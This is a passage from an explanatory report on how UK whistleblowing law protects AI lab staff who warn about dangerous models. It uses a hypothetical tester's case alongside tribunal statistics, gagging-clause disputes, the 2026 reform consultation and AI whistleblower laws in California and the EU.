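Ruth's protection is weakest when she speaks to a journalist. Her earlier report to her manager again meets one of the alternative conditions in section 43G, so the dispute would be about whether going to the press was reasonable. Much would depend on how the lab responded to that report. She would have a fair case if her manager told her to drop the subject and the model stayed on sale, but little reason to go to a newspaper if the lab restarted the tests within a week. A tribunal would also expect her to explain why she did not wait for the Institute's answer.

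Ruth's protection also depends on what she hands over. A journalist can report that the lab stopped six tests without knowing what the model said about growing a virus. If Ruth passes on the full transcripts, she may spread the information she is worried about, and a tribunal could easily find that unreasonable. The Act also does not protect her if making the disclosure is a crime, which it could be if the tests used classified government material and the Official Secrets Act 1989 applied to her.

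If Ruth had gone straight to the press, she might rely on section 43H, which covers exceptionally serious failures. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the legislation does not define "exceptionally serious" and leaves tribunals to decide case by case. A model that makes a mass killing easier sounds exceptionally serious, but section 43H requires Ruth to prove that it was. She may be unable to do so if nothing has gone wrong by the hearing, particularly as the lab holds most of the evidence about the model.

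An unprotected leak would also weaken the rest of her claim. The lab could say that it dismissed her for giving confidential information to a newspaper, and that her report to her manager had nothing to do with it. If the tribunal believed that, her whistleblowing dismissal claim would fail even though the earlier report was protected. She might still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, or compensation for any detriment the lab had inflicted because of the earlier report.

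### Evaluators and contractors

Labs also use outside testers for their models, and some of these testers may have no protection. If Ruth were a freelance consultant who ran her own business and tested models for several labs, she probably would not be a worker under the Act, and a lab could end her contract because of her warning.

She is better protected if an evaluation company employs her. She is then a worker of that company, and section 43C lets her report the lab's conduct to the lab itself if she reasonably believes the failure is mainly the lab's. Her employer can't lawfully punish her for doing so. If the company supplies her to work inside the lab, section 43K may also let her claim against the lab, depending on who sets her terms in practice.

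But the Act protects individuals, so the evaluation company has no whistleblowing claim if the lab retaliates by ending its access to the lab's models. An evaluator who knows her employer could lose its main client over a warning has a reason to stay quiet, even if the law protects her own job.

### Gagging clauses

Most employees with inside knowledge have signed confidentiality terms, and some have promised not to criticise the company. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer so far as it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". The law firm Riaa Barker Gillette adds that, under the common law, no non-disclosure agreement can stop someone from reporting a crime to the police.

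The rest of the clause stays in force. A term that bars Ruth from speaking to outsiders is void for her report to the journalist only if the Act protects that report, which is uncertain. If she makes the report and it turns out not to be protected, the lab can sue her for breach of contract. The ordinary courts would hear that case, and they usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's legal costs, which employment tribunals rarely do.

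Section 43J offers even less protection against a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company. The Act protects disclosures of information, and much criticism is opinion. Ruth might be free to reveal that the lab stopped six tests, but the clause could still bar her from saying its leaders are reckless. Section 43J also applies only to agreements between workers and their employers, so it does not override a confidentiality agreement between a lab and an evaluation company.

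In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London protested against a clause of this kind. The Washington Post first reported the protest on 3 November. The clause bans criticism of Google even after people leave, and staff had petitioned their bosses to remove it, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that UK staff began checking their contracts after two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that insider leaks are often the only way the public learns about harms from AI.

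Google told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club adds that the company has begun dropping the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee responded that a clause Google can't enforce serves only to intimidate people.

Google's assurance gives former staff some protection. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can hold a company to a promise like this if someone has relied on it, though the company may be able to withdraw it with reasonable notice. Current employees get much less protection, because the reported promise concerns criticism after they leave, and Google could still discipline them under their existing contracts.

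Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in 2026, spoke out before Google gave its UK staff this assurance. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. In *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been prepared to lose her job but that "being sued by Google is different". The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* that the Act can cover disclosures people make after leaving a job. But Liguori's main complaint was that Google was complicit in genocide, and to rely on section 43J she would have had to show that she had disclosed information about a relevant failure and that going to the press was reasonable.

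### The nearest tribunal case

A claim by another DeepMind engineer, who is anonymous, may test some of these points. He used internal forums, emails and flyers to object to Google's supply of technology to the Israeli military. He also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, against Google's 2025 decision to drop its ban on developing AI for weapons and surveillance. Google dismissed him in October 2025, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a statement from Foxglove, the campaign group that supports him, but Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates the dismissal to September.

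He is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and whistleblowing detriment. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies. No ruling has been reported.

The engineer's whistleblowing claim concerns how customers use the technology, so it will probably not settle whether a dangerous model "endangers" anyone under the Act. It relies on the heading for breach of a legal obligation, in this case the duty to prevent genocide under international law. Google could reply that this duty falls on states, but under *Babula* the engineer may still succeed if he reasonably believed that it bound the company. The way he raised his concerns may cause him more difficulty. An email to a manager is clearly a disclosure to the employer,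 but a flyer for colleagues may not be. After *Kong*, Google could also argue that it objected to the leafleting and not to the information in the leaflets.

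## How well has the Act worked, and what would reform change?

The evidence on how well the Act works comes from industries other than AI. The fullest source is *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the government by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton.

### What the government's study found

Between September and December 2023, the researchers reviewed 67 publications, ran six focus groups and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, eight employers and 13 prescribed persons. Few employers agreed to take part, and only two came to the employers' focus group. The researchers acknowledged that people whose managers listened and fixed the problem are hard to find, so most of what they heard was negative. They did not conclude whether the Act is effective overall. The study is a good guide to how the Act can fail people, but it can't show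 how often it does.

The researchers had hoped to get firmer evidence from tribunal judgments. They downloaded 6,784 case documents and tried to have an AI model extract the grounds, outcome and reasons in each case. They gave up because the model made too many errors on 25 cases that they had read themselves. Today's models are far better, so someone could probably do this now.

Using official statistics, the researchers made a rougher estimate that 38% of whistleblowing claims closed between April 2014 and March 2021 ended in the employee's favour, compared with 42% of tribunal claims of all kinds. On these figures, whistleblowers do slightly worse than claimants overall. The 38% probably includes settlements, because two of the publications the researchers reviewed reported success rates of between 3% and 21% after the full tribunal process.

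Most of the whistleblowers in the study felt that their employer had victimised them for speaking up, and many found the tribunal almost as bad, describing it as "soul destroying" and "exhausting". They had to argue technical points of law against well-funded employers, usually without legal aid, which is available only if the claim also involves discrimination. One whistleblower's insurer wanted an assessment of the claim's merits, which nobody could properly make until the employer finished a long-delayed grievance process. A few were more positive. One welcomed the fact that losing claimants do not normally pay the employer's costs, and another had brought a claim without a lawyer at no direct expense.

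Participants also found the Act's definitions vague and narrow. Many employers and regulators accept reports from volunteers, suppliers and contractors, but the Act may not protect the people who make them. An outside tester invited to use an AI lab's hotline, for example, might reasonably assume that they are legally protected if they do.

The findings on regulators are the most relevant to AI. Technology was one of several sectors with no specific prescribed person. Three sectors (public administration, health and financial services) accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons reported, though the researchers doubted the accuracy of some of the data. Whistleblowers were surprised to learn that most prescribed persons have no power to protect them from retaliation. According to the National Law Review, these bodies tend to treat a report as intelligence about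 an organisation rather than as an individual's case to resolve.

Another problem is employers who do nothing. In an open letter, Protect (2025) said that 40% of the people who called its advice line in 2024 had been ignored when they raised a concern. The true rate across all workplaces could be much lower, since someone whose employer dealt with the problem has little reason to call.

### Why tribunal claims are rising

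Whistleblowing claims seem to have more than doubled in a year, from 2,928 to 6,842, according to *Employment tribunal claims* (Ollivent, 2026), a post for the law firm Linklaters. The post labels these totals 2023/24 and 2024/25, but they come from statistics published in June 2026, so the labels are probably a year out.

Part of the increase comes from the way officials count claims. The breakdown by type covers only claims on a new case management system, and the tribunals have been moving cases onto it gradually. The Ministry of Justice warns in *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) that this makes comparisons with the previous year's totals "meaningless". Across the old and new systems, claims by individuals rose by 39% in 2025/26, while the seven types of claim in Ollivent's table together doubled. Scaling down the whistleblowing figure to correct for this gap gives a rise of about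 60%. This estimate is crude because the new system may not have affected every type of claim equally, but it suggests that whistleblowing claims did increase, and faster than most other claims.

Nobody has established the cause of the rise. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) lists three possible causes: better channels for speaking up, worse corporate governance, and AI tools that make it quicker to complain. *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising*, by the HR consultancy Empowering People Group, suggests that employees who haven't worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal may present their case as whistleblowing, which requires no minimum length of service. In January 2027 the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months, so if such claims are common, whistleblowing's share of claims should drop.

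There is good evidence that AI tools have played some part in the rise in tribunal claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports judges' warnings that AI is making submissions longer and more complex. Ollivent describes June 2026 guidance from the tribunals' presidents that partly attributes a surge in interim relief applications to AI. Applications used to run at about 20 a year, and most tribunals now receive about that many each month. Some of these will be hopeless. But interim relief is obscure and has a seven-day deadline, so a chatbot that mentions it on the day of a dismissal could also help people with strong cases.

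Employers' lawyers argue that many of the new claims are weak. Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims zero success* reports that none of 519 cases succeeded in one quarter of 2025/26, and describes many claims as workplace grievances "dressed up as whistleblowing". But most claims are settled or withdrawn before any judgment, and a good settlement should not be counted as a failure for the claimant.

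The rise harms strong claims as well as weak ones, because they all wait in the same queue. Tribunals received 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026 and closed only 6,100, according to the next edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. That left 70,000 open, 51% more than a year earlier. Some claimants wait more than two years for a hearing date. If Ruth, the invented lab employee who warned about biological weapons, filed today, her lab might replace the model several times before a tribunal heard her case.

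### What the consultation would change for AI insiders

The government opened a consultation on the whistleblowing framework on 12 October 2026. According to the government's consultation page, it closes on 8 January 2027. Ministers plan to respond later in 2027 and have set no date for any change in the law.

On the day the consultation opened, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI companies to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He also announced work on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

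According to Osborne Clarke, the consultation considers clarifying whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks and corruption. Doing this through guidance could reassure employees, but tribunals would still have to apply the current wording. Parliament could instead add a category to section 43B, as it did for sexual harassment in April 2026. A category for AI could cover the concerns that fit the existing ones worst, such as a lab breaking its own voluntary safety policy, or lawful conduct that threatens something other than health or the environment.

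If the new heading covered only harm that is "likely", an employer could still argue that a small chance of a catastrophe does not count. Referring to a serious risk instead would avoid this problem, but the heading would also need some limit, or any disagreement about whether to release a model could become a whistleblowing dispute.

Extending the Act to more groups could protect freelance testers, who may currently have no claim if a lab drops them for raising a concern. It would not help an evaluation company that loses access to a lab's models, unless Parliament also gave rights to organisations. The government's separate consultation on employment status could also change which contractors count as workers, though that would affect many employment rights besides whistleblowing.

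**Reports to regulators.** A worker who reports to a prescribed person must currently reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Removing this condition would help AI employees who see only part of the evidence. For example, someone who finds two alarming test results but can't see the rest of the data could report them without first deciding what they prove. The worker would still have to reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing or danger.

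This change would not help people who report to the AI Security Institute unless ministers also made the Institute a prescribed person. They could do that by amending the existing order, without a new Act of Parliament. The Institute might have reservations, since it depends partly on labs' cooperation and they may be less open with a body that also collects complaints about them. But unlike a borough council, it has the expertise to understand a warning like Ruth's.

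The government is also considering whether the Act should expressly protect disclosures to trade unions. A union could help an employee word a report, then raise the concern without naming them. Few union officials could judge whether a model is dangerous, so this route would work best as a way to reach someone who could.

The largest proposal for employers, as Osborne Clarke describes it, is a legal duty to have whistleblowing procedures that work in practice, set them out in a written policy and follow up reports. The duty could apply to all public-sector employers and to private ones with at least 50 employees. They would have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to assess each report and decide what to do, but would not have to investigate every one formally. Employers that broke the duty could face civil penalties.

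Unlike the Act, this would give Ruth a right to have her warning considered before anyone retaliates against her. But the lab would still judge its own conduct, and could release the model even after following up her report properly. The threshold could also exempt small AI companies and evaluators, some of which do highly sensitive work.

Reform would give employees who say they were dismissed for whistleblowing 14 days to apply for interim relief instead of seven. The extra week would help someone who has to find a lawyer and work out which confidential documents they can show the lawyer. Contractors would not benefit, because only employees can apply.

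The government also wants the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex economic crime, to pay people for information about serious fraud, bribery or corruption. Informants, who would not have to be workers, would receive a share of the company's fine if their information was significant and original and led to successful enforcement. Lawyers disagree about the idea. *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports warnings that it could backfire, while the white-collar crime lawyers in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) consider it an "inevitable" step forward.

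The scheme would rarely apply to AI safety. An employee with evidence that a lab had defrauded investors by faking its safety tests might qualify. But Ruth would get nothing for reporting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which could do far more harm than fraud.

None of the options that Osborne Clarke lists would restrict non-disparagement clauses, change how tribunals decide why an employer dismissed someone, or make it easier to go to the press. An employer could still argue, as Ling Kong's did, that it dismissed an employee because of how she raised a concern and not because of the concern itself.

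### Should the law force employers to act?

Protect wants employers to have a duty to investigate disclosures, which goes further than the proposed duty to follow them up. The House of Lords backed a duty to investigate in 2025, while Parliament was debating the Employment Rights Act, but that duty did not become law. Protect points to the inquiries into the Post Office scandal, the Grenfell Tower fire and infected blood, where whistleblowers spoke up and nobody acted. It also cites a 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which found that tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases and that more than half of those tips came from employees.

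This evidence shows that warnings are valuable and that ignoring them can be disastrous, but not that a legal duty would make a reluctant employer investigate well. For a serious warning about an AI model, the difference between the two duties may be small, since a lab can hardly assess the merits without looking at the test results. It probably matters more who enforces the duty and whether they can see those results themselves.

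The usual objection to a duty to investigate is the burden on employers, who would have to look into weak complaints as well as strong ones at a time when AI tools are making complaints easier to write. Grant Thornton found reports that some people use the whistleblowing rules tactically, but could not tell how many. The burden is a reasonable concern for a firm with 60 staff and no legal department, but much less so for a leading AI lab, which can easily afford to pay someone independent to investigate a safety warning.

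Other campaigners want a new public body. Protect (2025) called for an independent Whistleblowing Commissioner with enforcement powers, as part of the new commission on ethics and integrity. Others, including the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer and the campaign group WhistleblowersUK, want a separate Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards and act against employers, so that whistleblowers would not have to enforce the law alone.

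Some whistleblowers oppose the Office. Eileen Chubb, a former care worker who founded the charity Compassion in Care, campaigns instead for "Edna's Law", which would impose criminal penalties on people who ignore whistleblowers or retaliate against them. The government's proposals include only civil penalties.

A general whistleblowing office would give AI employees somewhere to report concerns. It would still need technical help to assess those concerns, most likely from the AI Security Institute. Making the Institute a prescribed person would be quicker and cheaper, but it could not punish a lab for retaliating.

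### AI whistleblower laws elsewhere

The United States and the European Union have gone further than Britain in writing whistleblower rules specifically for AI. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, already advises companies to train staff on whistleblower protections and investigate concerns quickly. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Status | Whom and what it covers | Main difference from the British Act |
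|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | Names AI dangers directly and requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | In application since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who report breaches of the AI Act | Covers more people, and the employer must prove that its treatment of them was justified |
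| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025, which lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027 | Employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers, involving AI | Would prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights |

California's law fits Ruth's concern best. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee therefore does not have to show that the disaster is more likely than not. The largest developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the anonymous channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job involves dealing with safety risks. An engineer on another team who came across the same evidence would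 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The EU covers many more people but protects them only if they report a breach of the AI Act, so Article 87 does not cover a danger that breaks none of that Act's rules. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a requirement that skipping safety tests could break. Britain has no comparable AI statute, so copying Article 87 would achieve little. A heading based on California's definition of danger could work without any other AI law.

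Labs could improve some of this without waiting for Parliament. They could name the AI Security Institute in their whistleblowing procedures, drop their non-disparagement clauses and publish their policies so that outsiders can check them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, of seven leading AI companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy. The British proposal would require employers to explain their procedures in a policy, but employees would gain more if they could read that policy before taking the job.
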